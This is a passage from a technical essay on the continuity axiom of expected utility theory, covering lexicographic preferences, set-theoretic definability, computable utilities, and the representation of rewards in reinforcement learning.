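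Continuity is very convenient because it turns a list of utilities into one number, but it settles less about infinite lotteries. Hájek and Nover (2008) discuss the Pasadena game in *Complex Expectations*. Its payoffs alternate between gains and losses that grow so fast that the game has no expected value. The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game in every case. Terrence Fine showed that the standard axioms, including continuity, are compatible with any finite values for these two games and the St. Petersburg game, so an agent can satisfy all the axioms and still value Pasadena above Altadena.

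Continuity also differs from independence in whether observed choices can refute it. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, call continuity a "basic (and empirically untestable) regularity condition" and contrast it with completeness, transitivity and independence, which they treat as behavioural properties corresponding to kinds of rationality. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, agree that neither the Archimedean axiom nor mixture continuity is falsifiable in principle. Two choices in Allais's example are enough to reveal a conflict with independence, but no finite series of refusals to risk death for a dollar contradicts the Archimedean axiom, since the person might still accept some smaller risk.

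If a lexicographic agent and a continuous one make the same choices in every situation they ever face, the lexicographic agent can't be doing worse because of its preferences. A critic would have to object to the preferences themselves, as in the argument from small steps. This doesn't prove that rationality permits violations of continuity, because a norm can apply to preferences that never show up in choices.

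*VNM expected utility theory* proposes to keep the axiom by reinterpreting utility as a record of "strong" preferences only. In any given set of possible outcomes, a preference is strong if its strength is some non-zero fraction of the strongest preference's. When immortality is at stake, a preference for green socks over red is not strong. This makes the axiom acceptable but gives up the aim of representing all the agent's preferences. For the survival agent, utility would leave out the preference about the dollar.

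### Continuity and completeness

All of this assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about that assumption. Dropping it also limits which continuity axioms the agent can satisfy. Galaabaatar and colleagues credit Dubra with proving in 2011 that, for finitely many prizes, a transitive preference relation with at least one strict preference must be complete if it satisfies independence, mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom. McCarthy and Mikkola extended this to convex sets of any dimension in 2018, and Galaabaatar and colleagues show that independence isn't needed.

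The main step of the proof is short. Suppose the agent can't compare C with D, and some lottery B is worse than both. Consider the lotteries on the line from B to C that are at most as good as C and at most as good as D. None of them ties with C, since C would then be at most as good as D, and none ties with D for the same reason. So these are also the lotteries on the line that are worse than both. By mixture continuity they form a closed set, and the Archimedean axiom, in the form used here, makes the same set open. A non-empty set of points on a line segment that is both open and closed must be the whole segment. C therefore belongs to it and is worse than itself. (If no such B exists, some lottery is better than both, and the argument runs in reverse.)

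Anyone who thinks a rational agent may find two careers or two lives incomparable must therefore reject one of the two continuity conditions. The conflict is clearest for an agent with almost no preferences. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) shows that the traditional Archimedean axiom rules out such a maximally uninformative preference relation and replaces it with a weaker axiom that applies only to non-trivial preferences.

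### Conditions on the set of lotteries

Countable boundedness is even less plausible as a requirement of rationality. If, for every countable list of lotteries, an agent prefers some other lottery to everything on the list, it is hard to see what the agent has done wrong, since there might be uncountably many increasingly good lotteries.

Money pumps can't show that the length of the long-ray agent's ordering is irrational, though the agent may be exploitable because it violates independence. Any finite or countable series of offers to the agent involves only lotteries whose values lie below some countable ordinal. That segment of the ray fits into an interval of real numbers, so a real-valued utility function represents the agent's preferences over everything it is offered. Any series of offers that takes the agent's money would therefore also work on an agent with that utility function.

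The condition often follows from more plausible ones. Suppose there are countably many outcomes and the agent satisfies betweenness for countable mixtures. A lottery A can't be better than all its possible outcomes, because A is a mixture of them and would then be worse than itself. Similarly, it can't be worse than all of them. So some outcome is at least as good as A and some outcome is at least as bad, which means the outcomes bound the ordering. If the ordering also satisfies mixture continuity, it has an order representation. This result doesn't apply to the penalty ordering, which violates betweenness, or to the long-ray ordering, which satisfies betweenness but has uncountably many outcomes.

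Debreu's theorem requires separability, which is a property of the space of lotteries and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Under the distance used above, the space is separable exactly when there are countably many outcomes. If a person might die at any instant in the next hour, there are uncountably many outcomes, so the space isn't separable. The defect is in this way of measuring distance, which makes dying at noon and dying a nanosecond later as far apart as any two outcomes can be.

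A similar condition appears in the theory of incomplete preferences. McCarthy and colleagues ask when an incomplete ordering that satisfies independence can be represented by a set of linear real-valued functions, so that A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a value as B. Mixture continuity guarantees this only when the dimension is countable. For uncountable dimensions, they add "countable domination", which requires a countable list of gains such that every gain is at most finitely many times as large as some gain on the list. They interpret this condition both as a much weaker relative of the Archimedean axiom and as a limit on dimension. On the second interpretation, it restricts the number of independent kinds of gain, which depends on both what the agent has preferences about and how it ranks them.

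## Whether such orderings can be defined or computed

An agent has to apply its preferences to the choices it faces. If the only proof that an ordering exists relies on the axiom of choice, nobody can use the proof to work out which of two lotteries is better, build an agent with those preferences, or check whether an existing agent has them. Richter and Wong write in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, "I can't use a preference that I can't compute." They say the same of preferences that the agent can't define.

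Some universes of sets obey all the other standard axioms but don't contain some of the earlier orderings, so the existence of those orderings depends on an optional assumption about infinite sets. To a sceptic, an objection to real-valued utility that rests on this assumption seems to concern set theory more than rational choice.

The strength of the sceptic's objection depends on the ordering and on whether the sceptic wants it defined or computed. A definition has to fix which lottery is better, even if nobody can find out, while a computation has to produce the answer in finitely many steps.

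### Rules that need no choice

The survival agent's ordering, the simplest counterexample to real-valued utility, is easy to define. The agent compares the probabilities of survival and, if they are equal, the probabilities of the dollar. Neither this definition nor the proof that no real-valued utility represents the ordering needs the axiom of choice. The proof involves picking a fraction from each of many intervals, but we can always pick the first one in a fixed list of all the fractions that falls in the interval.

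A 1988 theorem about Borel orderings, by Leo Harrington, David Marker and Saharon Shelah, shows how typical this example is. An ordering of lotteries over countably many outcomes is Borel if we can build its rule from comparisons between single probabilities and fractions, using "not" and countably long chains of "and" and "or", nested to the depth of any countable ordinal. Rules that use sums, limits or expected values are all Borel.

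*On countable cofinality of definable chains in Borel partial orders* (Kanovei 2013) uses the theorem, which covers every complete and transitive Borel ordering. For each such ordering, there is a countable ordinal α such that we can assign every lottery a sequence of 0s and 1s of length α, and the better of two lotteries has the 1 at the first place where their sequences differ. For the survival agent, the sequence can be the binary digits of the survival probability followed by those of the probability of the dollar, which takes ω + ω places. Chipman's lexicographic lists also represent any ordering, but they may be uncountably long, whereas countable lists are enough for Borel orderings, whether or not they satisfy independence.

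It follows that no Borel ordering contains an increasing chain with one lottery for each countable ordinal. Suppose sequences of some countable length allow such a chain, and let α be the shortest such length. Each sequence in the chain first differs from the next one at some place, where it has a 0 and the next has a 1. There are only countably many places, so uncountably many of the sequences share a place d. Let x and y be two of these, with y later in the chain, and let x′ be the sequence right after x. If x and y agreed before d, then x′ would agree with both of them there and would have a 1 at d, where y has a 0. Then x′ would rank above y, which is impossible because x′ comes no later than y in the chain. So x and y differ before d. Cutting these uncountably many sequences off at d therefore gives a chain of the same kind whose sequences are shorter than α, which contradicts the choice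 of α.

The same argument applies to the reversed ordering, so Borel orderings have no decreasing chains of this length either. The penalty ordering has such a chain, since E₁, E₂ and so on get worse through all the countable ordinals. Therefore no Borel rule can specify it, whatever further axioms one adds to set theory.

### Long orderings with a definition

Kanovei describes a ranking of endless sequences of 0s and 1s that is not Borel, has length ω₁ and needs no axiom of choice. Given a fixed list of all the fractions, each sequence describes a set of fractions, with a 1 at place n if the nth fraction belongs to the set. Each set has a longest initial part, starting from the bottom, that is well-ordered. The set's level is the order type of this part, meaning the countable ordinal that has the same order. A set with no least member, for instance, has level 0. Kanovei ranks the sequences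 by the levels of their sets. Every countable ordinal is the level of some set of fractions, so no real-valued function can represent the ranking.

We can turn this into a ranking of lotteries with two outcomes by reading the set from the binary digits of the probability p of the first outcome. (If p has two binary expansions, we use the one that ends in 0s, and p = 1 can have level 0.) Every interval of probabilities contains lotteries of every level, because the interval fixes only the first few digits, which determine whether finitely many fractions belong to the set. Below those that belong, there is room for a well-ordered set of any countable order type, followed by an endless descending sequence that stops the well-ordered part from continuing. So if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C ties with B. The ranking therefore satisfies Garrabrant's A1, A2 and A3, as his example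 did, but it doesn't need a well-ordering of uncountably many groups.

An agent that reads the digits one at a time cannot use this ranking. However many digits it has read, the lottery could still have any level, so it can never conclude that one lottery is better than another.

### What the long-ray ordering needs

The long-ray ordering has one outcome for each countable ordinal, and constructing it involved choosing a function for each ordinal. A different construction would still involve uncountably many choices, because the finished ordering contains enough information to recover them.

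Let β be a countable ordinal above 0, and consider the lotteries that yield outcome β with probability p and outcome 0 otherwise. By betweenness, these lotteries improve as p rises. By mixture continuity, each outcome below β ties with one of these lotteries, at exactly one value of p. Better outcomes have higher values, so the values for all the outcomes below β form a set of real numbers with the order type of β. Between each value and the next one up (or 1, if there is no next one), we take the first fraction in our list. These fractions also have the order type of β, so the ordering determines a set of fractions that encodes β.

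For example, outcomes 0, 1 and 2 tie with a 0, 1/2 and 3/4 chance of outcome 3, respectively. We can list the fractions between 0 and 1 as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and so on. The first fraction on the list between 0 and 1/2 is 1/3, the first between 1/2 and 3/4 is 2/3, and the first between 3/4 and 1 is 4/5. These are the second, third and ninth on the list, so we can encode the set as the decimal 0.011000001.

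If we do this for every β, no two ordinals share a code, because their sets of fractions have different order types. The ordering therefore gives us a sequence of ω₁ distinct real numbers without any arbitrary choices. This works for any ordering of these lotteries that satisfies betweenness and mixture continuity and ranks the outcomes in the order of the ordinals.

In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory that contains no such sequence. A model is a universe of sets in which the axioms hold. Solovay's model satisfies the standard axioms, except that the axiom of choice is replaced by *dependent choice*, which permits an infinite series of choices where each may depend on the one before. He had to assume that set theory is consistent with the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from below by the usual operations. In this model, every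 set of real numbers has a well-defined length, and every uncountable set of reals contains a perfect set, which is a non-empty closed set with no isolated points. A perfect set has as many members as the real line.

Suppose the model contained a sequence of ω₁ distinct reals. These reals would form an uncountable set, which would contain a perfect set. Their order in the sequence would well-order the perfect set, and matching its members with the real numbers would then well-order the real line. We could group the reals between 0 and 1 so that two are in the same group exactly when they differ by a rational number, and take the first member of each group in this ordering. Giuseppe Vitali proved that the resulting set has no well-defined length, but Solovay proved that every set of reals in the model has one. So the model has no such sequence and no long-ray ordering.

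The full axiom of choice does not guarantee that the ordering is definable. Solovay built his model inside a larger one that satisfies the axiom. In the larger model, according to a lemma of Jacques Stern that Kanovei quotes, no formula can define a sequence of ω₁ distinct reals, even if it uses particular real numbers and ordinals as parameters. The long-ray ordering exists in that model, but no formula of this kind defines it.

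The long-ray ordering does have a definition under Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which limits the universe to sets that arise in stages by explicit definitions. This axiom supplies a definable well-ordering of the real numbers, which Kanovei uses to define sequences of length ω₁. For each countable ordinal β, we can take the first real in this well-ordering that encodes a set of fractions with the order type of β, and let that set determine the lengths of the pieces in f_β. Whether the long-ray ordering can be defined therefore depends on further axioms, which the standard ones don't settle.

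#### Removing the choices

This is a serious objection to the long-ray ordering as a model of an agent, but it concerns the outcomes. If each outcome includes a code for its own ordinal, we no longer need to choose a code.

Suppose there is one outcome for each set of fractions, with the level that Kanovei's ranking gives the set. If an outcome has level β, the fractions in the well-ordered part of its set correspond to the pieces of the long ray below β. For β of at least 2, we again give the first piece a length of 1/2. The other pieces share the remaining 1/2 in proportion to 1/2ⁿ, where n is the position of the piece's fraction in our list. For β = 1, we use f(t) = t as before. This gives every outcome above level 0 a scoring function without any choices, and a lottery's value is again the level at which its average score is zero. Lotteries that yield only outcomes of level 0 have value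 0.

The earlier proofs still work because they used only the shape of each outcome's score and the limits on its size. Two outcomes at the same level may have different scoring functions, but they tie as sure outcomes. The values of any lottery's outcomes still have a countable upper bound, since each outcome includes a list of the ordinals below its own level. The ordering is therefore complete, transitive and mixture continuous, and it satisfies betweenness. It also has outcomes at every countable level, so it has no real-valued utility. Uncountably many outcomes share each level above 0, so the ordering doesn't single out one code for each ordinal, and the argument from Solovay's model doesn't apply.

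The case that betweenness and mixture continuity fail to guarantee a utility function therefore doesn't depend on the axiom of choice. A sceptic must instead object that the ordering can't be computed. This objection is strong, because an agent that learns only finitely many members and non-members of each set can't rank two of these outcomes.

### Whether Mennen's agent needs the axiom of choice

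Mennen's agent values the coin-tossing lottery L at 1 and every finite lottery at 0. In *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, he asks readers whether such an agent is possible without the axiom of choice. Dependent choice alone is not enough to prove that one exists.

The reason is a family of results known as automatic continuity. Honig (1994), in *Functional Analytic Axioms and Set Theory*, assumes dependent choice and that all sets have the Baire property, and proves that every linear function from a Banach space to the real numbers is continuous. A Banach space is a vector space with a measure of size in which every sequence whose terms eventually stay arbitrarily close together has a limit. Honig credits Wright (1973), in *All operators on a Hilbert space are bounded*, with the same approach for a narrower class of linear maps that already includes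 real-valued ones. Karagila (2012), in *The Axiom of Choice and Self-Duality of Vector Spaces*, draws the same conclusion. Shelah showed, without assuming an inaccessible cardinal, that Honig's assumptions are consistent if the standard axioms are.

A set has the Baire property if it differs from an open set only by a meagre set. A set is meagre if countably many closed sets with empty interior cover it, and analysts treat such sets as negligible. Baire's theorem, which follows from dependent choice, implies that no non-empty open set in a Banach space is meagre.

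To apply the result, let V be a linear representation of preferences over all infinite lotteries with outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …. We can extend V to every list of numbers whose absolute values have a finite sum. Any such list can be written as aA − bB, where A and B are lotteries and a and b are not negative, and we give it the value aV(A) − bV(B). Because V is linear, this value is the same however the list is written. These lists form a Banach space, in which the size of a list is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

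Honig's proof, adapted to this case, starts by supposing that V is not continuous. Then for each k there is a list yₖ whose size is at most 1/2ᵏ but whose value is greater than k or less than −k. For Mennen's agent, we can construct such a list by subtracting from L the version of L that stops after n tosses. The difference has a value of 1 and a size of 2/2ⁿ, so multiplying it by k + 1 gives a suitable yₖ when n is large enough.

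In an infinite row of switches, switch k adds yₖ to a running total when it is on. The sizes of the yₖ shrink so fast that the sum converges for every setting of the switches. Let Bₘ be the set of settings for which the value of the sum lies between −m and m. Every setting belongs to some Bₘ, so by Baire's theorem at least one Bₘ is not meagre. Since this Bₘ has the Baire property, we can fix finitely many switches so that all settings of the rest, apart from a meagre set, are in Bₘ.

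Choose a switch k greater than 2m that is not among the fixed ones. Flipping it turns meagre sets into meagre sets, so some setting is in Bₘ both before and after the flip. The two sums differ by yₖ, and both have values between −m and m, so the value of yₖ lies between −2m and 2m. But that value is also greater than k or less than −k, which is a contradiction. Therefore V is continuous.

A continuous linear function on this space is bounded on lotteries, and the value it gives an infinite lottery is the limit of the values it gives the lottery's truncations. V is therefore the expectation of a bounded utility function. So if dependent choice holds and all sets have the Baire property, neither Mennen's agent nor any other agent whose linear representation is not an expected utility exists.

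Even if we accept full choice, Mennen's V cannot be a Borel function. If it were, every Bₘ would be a Borel set. All Borel sets have the Baire property, as Honig mentions, so the proof would again lead to a contradiction. So no Borel rule can specify an agent like Mennen's in any universe of sets.

Agents with unbounded utility face the same difficulty. If such an agent ranks every infinite lottery and satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom, it has a linear representation that is unbounded and therefore discontinuous. Christiano's argument and Lin's journey showed that such agents violate attractive principles for infinite mixtures. The theorem implies that proving such an agent exists requires more than dependent choice. I think this is the sceptic's best result, since it supports bounded utility without assuming countable independence. It doesn't affect the proposal to keep unbounded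 utility but admit only lotteries with finite expected absolute utility, because these lotteries don't fill the whole Banach space.

Ord's infinite expected utilities also depend on the axiom of choice, because they require an ultrafilter in which no single position determines which sets are large. Karagila notes that such an ultrafilter lacks the Baire property, so none exists under the assumptions above. In every remaining ultrafilter, a set is large exactly when it contains one fixed position. If that position is the tenth, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents the same number as 10, 10, 10, …, so Ord's ω equals 10 and his construction produces only the real numbers.

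### Lotteries with finite descriptions

Suppose an agent considers only lotteries that somebody can describe to it. A description is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. We can list the strings in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, so there are only countably many. Many infinite lotteries have short descriptions. One sentence is enough for the coin-tossing lottery, and irrational probabilities such as 1/√2 are no obstacle. (We do have to fix the language first. Otherwise "the first lottery that has no description" would cause trouble.)

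Any complete and transitive ordering of countably many options has an order representation, so real numbers can represent any agent's preferences over the lotteries it can describe. This includes the long-ray agent, since only countably many of its outcomes have names. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, make the same observation about bundles of goods. They call a quantity computable if a program can calculate its digits, and that program's number can serve as a name for the quantity. Traders can therefore communicate prices and quantities "without needing an uncountable vocabulary".

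This concession to real-valued utility costs its critics little, because the numbers may be useless for evaluating mixtures. Consider the survival agent again, and suppose all probabilities are fractions. List the fractions from 0 to 1, beginning with 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. If the survival probability s is the nth on the list and the probability of the dollar is m, let the value of the lottery be

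m/2ⁿ + the sum of 1/2ʲ over every j for which the jth fraction is less than s.

If two lotteries have the same survival probability s, the one with the higher m has the higher value. If their survival probabilities differ, the sum for the lottery with the higher s includes 1/2ⁿ for the lower survival probability, which is at least as much as the dollar can contribute to the other lottery's sum. It also includes a positive term for every fraction between the two survival probabilities, so it is strictly greater. These values therefore represent the order of the lotteries, which no real-valued function can do when all real probabilities are available.

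Death has a value of 0, life has a value of 0.75, and life plus a dollar has a value of 1. An even chance of death or life plus a dollar has a value above 0.62, although the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5. No other choice of numbers would satisfy the averaging rule, because the agent violates the Archimedean axiom.

A theorist who only wants to record rankings can therefore limit the theory to lotteries that can be described and represent every agent's preferences with real-valued utilities. But the theorist would still have to defend the Archimedean axiom to get utilities that combine with probabilities.

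### Probabilities as endless digits

An agent may receive each probability as a stream of digits rather than a formula, for example from a calculation or a measurement that becomes more precise over time. Any decision it reaches in finite time depends on only finitely many of those digits.

If the agent has a utility that it can compute to any required accuracy, it can confirm each of its strict preferences. It computes the utilities of both lotteries with an error of at most 1/10, then 1/100 and so on, until the ranges of possible values no longer overlap. If the agent who valued P at 0.56 and Q at 0.5 computed those figures with an error of at most 0.02, P must be worth at least 0.54 and Q at most 0.52, so the preference is confirmed. If two lotteries tie, the ranges always overlap, so the procedure never ends.

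Richter and Wong prove that, for bundles of goods with computable quantities, a preference has a computable utility if and only if the strict preference is computable. A strict preference is computable in their sense if a program, given the codes of two bundles, reports that the first is better exactly when it is. They stress that ties are generally not computable, so the construction of a utility can't rely on them. It instead assigns fractions between 0 and 1, in order of preference, to a list of bundles. The utility of any other bundle is the greatest lower bound of the fractions for the listed bundles that are better than it, or 1 if none is better.

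Such a result is not guaranteed when everything has to be computable. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) shows by example that the classical theorem on continuous preferences can fail in a computable setting.

Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* proves a similar result for lotteries. Suppose an agent's preferences are continuous and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that, for each finite lottery with fractions as probabilities and outcomes from a suitable countable list, a program can list the regions of better and worse lotteries. Then the agent maximises the expected value of a computable utility function. The theorem covers infinitely many outcomes and distributions such as the normal distribution.

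The usual way to measure an outcome's utility is to find a mixture that ties with it. Lopez-Wild points out that the classical proof shows that such a mixture exists but not how to compute its weight. The computable version approximates the weight using only strict preferences. In the example where $200 ties with a 0.8 chance of $300 and $100 otherwise, a program can confirm that a 0.79 chance is worse than $200 and that a 0.81 chance is better. It can then repeat this with closer values, such as 0.799 and 0.801, to find the utility of $200 to any accuracy without ever confirming the tie.

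Lopez-Wild argues that this standard is realistic because people, animals and any algorithms that count as agents are most likely no more powerful than Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited time and memory. It is also generous, because it sets no limit on how long the calculation takes.

#### Why the survival agent gets stuck

The survival agent fails this standard. Suppose lottery A gives survival with probability 0.5 and includes the dollar whenever the agent survives. Lottery B never includes the dollar, and its survival probability begins 0.5000. A is better if all the remaining digits are 0, but B is better if any of them is not. However many zeros the agent reads, a later digit could be nonzero, so it can never confirm that A is better.

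Seeing the program that generates the digits doesn't help in general. For any program H, suppose B's survival probability is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ if H stops at step n, and exactly 1/2 if H runs forever. We can calculate this probability to any accuracy by running H for long enough. A is better than B exactly when H never stops, so a procedure that confirmed all of the agent's strict preferences would also identify every program that runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

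This fits the general fact, used by Richter and Wong, that any computable strict preference of the kind they study is continuous. The survival agent's preferences are discontinuous where two survival probabilities become equal, so no program can implement them for all computable probabilities. The agent can use its second criterion only when it has another way to establish a tie, such as a proof. If survival in both lotteries depends on the same coin toss, for instance, the agent knows that the probabilities are equal without reading any digits. The ordering is simple to define, but whether the agent can apply it depends on how the lotteries are described to it.

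#### When a comparison has no answer yet

Constructive mathematics builds the limits on confirmation into its logic. A constructive proof that one of two statements is true must provide a way to tell which, so we can't assume that either A is better, B is better, or they tie. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) rebuilds expected utility theory on this basis. Its lotteries can depend on a quantity that the agent knows only to within an interval, and a statement counts as true where a precise enough interval would confirm it.

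Suppose one lottery pays a dollar with probability x, another pays a dollar with probability 0.5, and the agent can measure x with ever greater precision but never exactly. If the agent learns that x lies between 0.6 and 0.7, it prefers the first lottery. If x is exactly 0.5, every interval around it contains values that would make the first lottery better and values that would make the second better, so the agent can never rank them. But it isn't indifferent between them, because in Prasad's theory indifference over a range of values means that narrowing the range could never make either lottery preferable.

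Prasad shows that the classical expected utility theorem fails under this logic, even when preferences satisfy suitable versions of its axioms. It fails where the agent can't compare any two lotteries. The usual proof starts with two cases. If some lottery G is better than some lottery H, the proof uses them to fix the scale, and if not, it gives every lottery the same utility. Without the assumption that one of these cases holds, the proof can't begin.

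Prasad repairs the theorem with a condition called *minimal comparability*, which requires that we can assert either that some lottery is better than another or that the agent is indifferent among all of them. The basic version requires this only near each possible value of the unknown quantity. Utilities then exist locally, but they may rely on different pairs of lotteries in different places and so may not combine into a single utility for the whole range. A slightly stronger condition guarantees that one exists. The utilities are continuous functions of the unknown quantity, and they do not rank two lotteries wherever the agent can't compare them.

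Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, with bounded utility and a short program, satisfies the completeness axiom only in the sense that every comparison has an answer. The agent may not be able to find that answer when two options are equally good.

#### Finding the best option

An agent also has to choose from a menu, and when the menu is infinite, a computable utility may not be enough. Richter and Wong cite known examples of computable utilities for which no option with computable quantities is best within a budget. But they prove this can't happen if the utility is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two options is never worse than both of them.

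Garrabrant's axiom A4 makes a utility quasi-concave, although Richter and Wong's mixtures are bundles of goods rather than lotteries. If every budget has exactly one best bundle, a program can calculate that bundle from the prices and the money available. So, at least in this setting, the willingness to mix that Garrabrant wants to allow has a computational advantage, and that advantage doesn't require independence.

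### Finite precision

Computers usually store numbers with a fixed number of digits. The common double-precision format uses 64 bits and has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values from 0 to 1. With finitely many outcomes, a computer using this format can store only finitely many lotteries. Any complete and transitive ordering of these lotteries has an order representation in whole numbers, so the questions about uncountable orderings no longer arise.

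A single number is still inconvenient in the finite case. Suppose the computer stores each of the survival agent's lotteries as a pair (s, m) of double-precision probabilities. There are about 10³⁷ such pairs, and the agent never treats two different pairs as equally good. Ranking them all with one number each takes 123 bits, which is more than a double-precision number has. The program can instead keep both probabilities and compare s first and m second.

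The approximation s + εm also works in principle, and ε = 1/2⁵³ is small enough. The dollar comes only with survival, so m is never more than s, and the next survival probability the computer can store is more than s/2⁵³ above s. Therefore εm never outweighs a difference in survival. Double precision can store this ε but often can't store the sum exactly. For example, certain survival with an even chance of the dollar should have the value 1 + 1/2⁵⁴, but the computer rounds this to 1, the value of certain survival without the dollar.

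Rounding can also make an agent violate independence. Suppose A and C give survival for certain, and B gives it with probability 1 − 1/2⁵³, the largest double-precision number below 1. An agent that cares only about survival prefers A to B. Suppose A and B are each mixed with C, with a weight of 3/4 on C. The mixture of A and C has a survival probability of 1. The mixture of B and C should have a survival probability of 1 − 1/2⁵⁵, but there is no double-precision number between 1 − 1/2⁵³ and 1, so the computer rounds it to 1. The agent is then indifferent between the two mixtures, although independence requires it to prefer the one with A. The agent maximizes real-valued expected utility, which satisfies independence when computed exactly, so the violation comes entirely from rounding.

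## Decision procedures in AI systems

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. At each step the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a real-valued reward, and training pushes it towards actions with a higher expected total reward. Most of these agents therefore have a real-valued utility by design. Some researchers have proposed agents with several rewards ranked by priority, and for some theoretical agents the expected total doesn't exist. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers have to infer one from its choices.

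### What a single reward can express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences make this true. Their options are finite lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A single reward can express the agent's preferences exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Every transition t (an observation and the action that follows it) then has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, such that a history that starts with t and continues with h has utility

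u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The first four axioms give every history a real-valued utility, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The reward for a step could then be the resulting change in utility, but that change might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence by requiring that putting a step t in front of any two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t).

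*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this theorem alongside an earlier negative result by Abel and others. The negative result is that, for any finite environment of the standard kind, there is a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions) that no reward based only on the latest step can separate from the rest. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each, and its designer accepts only policies that press different colours in the two rooms. In the second room, green would have to earn more than red if the agent had pressed red in the first room, and less if it had pressed green, but a reward based only on the latest step can't depend on the first press.

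Goals of this type violate the fifth axiom, but real-valued utility can still represent them. A utility of 1 for histories with two colours and 0 for all others represents the designer's preferences over all lotteries, and the agent only needs to remember which button it pressed first.

Continuity matters more here, because without it a single number may not be enough to represent the preferences of even an agent with a perfect memory. The constrained Markov decision process, a common design for safe agents, violates both continuity and independence. The agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another at or above a limit. In a taxi version of an example from Bowling and colleagues, the taxi can drive fast (10 points for speed and −1 for safety), drive normally (2 and 1) or stay parked (0 and 3). Its expected safety score must not be negative, and any plan that meets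 this limit ranks above any plan that doesn't.

Driving normally is therefore better than driving fast. Suppose instead that the taxi tosses a coin and stays parked on heads. Driving normally on tails then gives expected scores of 1 for speed and 2 for safety, while driving fast on tails gives 5 and 1. Both plans now meet the safety limit, so the fast one is better, which violates independence. Continuity fails at the limit. An even chance of driving fast or normally scores 6 for speed and exactly 0 for safety, which is better than always driving normally. Any higher chance of driving fast breaks the limit, so the plan goes from better than normal driving to worse without ever being equally good.

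Real numbers can still represent the taxi's ranking. Suppose the taxi uses expected speed to rank plans that break the limit against each other. Adding 100 to the expected speed of every plan that meets the limit then gives an order representation. No linear representation exists, because the ranking violates independence.

#### Policies that run forever

The reward theorem covers only finite histories. To compare policies that never stop, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the lottery over histories it has produced so far is always at least as good as the other's. Without discounting, this assumption can give even an agent with a single real-valued reward preferences that no real-valued utility can represent.

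Suppose an agent gets one point each time it presses a button. For each number s between 0 and 1, let policy Pₛ press the button so that its total after n steps is nˢ, rounded down. With s = 1/2, for example, the total is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. Let Qₛ be the same policy with one extra press. Qₛ ends up permanently one point ahead of Pₛ, so it is better. If t is larger than s, Pₜ eventually gets permanently ahead of Qₛ, because nᵗ − nˢ grows without limit. A real-valued utility would therefore need a separate interval between the utilities of Pₛ and Qₛ for every s. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of s, and only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the real line.

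An agent can have an expected-utility representation for all its finite histories but no real-valued utility function that represents its ranking of policies. Two policies can also be left unranked if each keeps overtaking the other. The first problem disappears if we consider only policies that can be written as programs, because there are only countably many of them.

### Rewards in order of priority

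Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom, so that a reward becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically. They also give a condition under which the list needs exactly two numbers. Their Safety First axiom describes an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If the agent's preferences among safe lotteries are continuous, and it isn't indifferent among all of them, it ranks lotteries first by the probability of safety and then by expected utility given safety.

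The survival agent is of this type, and the earlier proof that it has no order representation applies to the whole class.

For an agent that acts over many steps, the two numbers interact. Give a safe end the safety score 0 and an unsafe end −1. If the rest of a history has expected scores u₁ for safety and u₂ for utility, then a safe, non-final event e at the start changes them to

u₁ and (1 + u₁)r(e) + γ(e)u₂.

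The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the agent stays safe to the end. If there is a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome later, a reward of 10 now adds only 9.

Shakerinava and colleagues' more general theorem is too strong, because it represents every agent of this sort by a finite list. Suppose each history consists of a single event repeated some finite number of times, and a longer history is always infinitely better than a shorter one. The earlier rule for the prizes g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on then compares two lotteries by the longest history to which they give different probabilities. This rule satisfies independence. It also satisfies their memorylessness axiom, since adding an event at the start of every history leaves the comparison unchanged. But it has infinitely many levels of priority, so no finite list represents it. This counterexample doesn't affect the theorem about a single unsafe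 outcome.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that in a finite environment with suitable discounting, a lexicographic agent has an optimal policy that never randomises and is best from every starting point, just like an agent with one reward. A constrained agent may need to randomise. For example, the constrained taxi's best plan is to drive fast with probability 3/4 and stay parked otherwise, which scores 7.5 for speed and 0 for safety. They attribute the difference to independence, which only the constrained agent violates. Continuity therefore contributes little to what makes ordinary reinforcement learning work.

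#### Whether real rewards are a trap

Samuel Alexander argues in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) that real-valued rewards cannot express some tasks, and that traditional reinforcement learning will therefore "probably not yield AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

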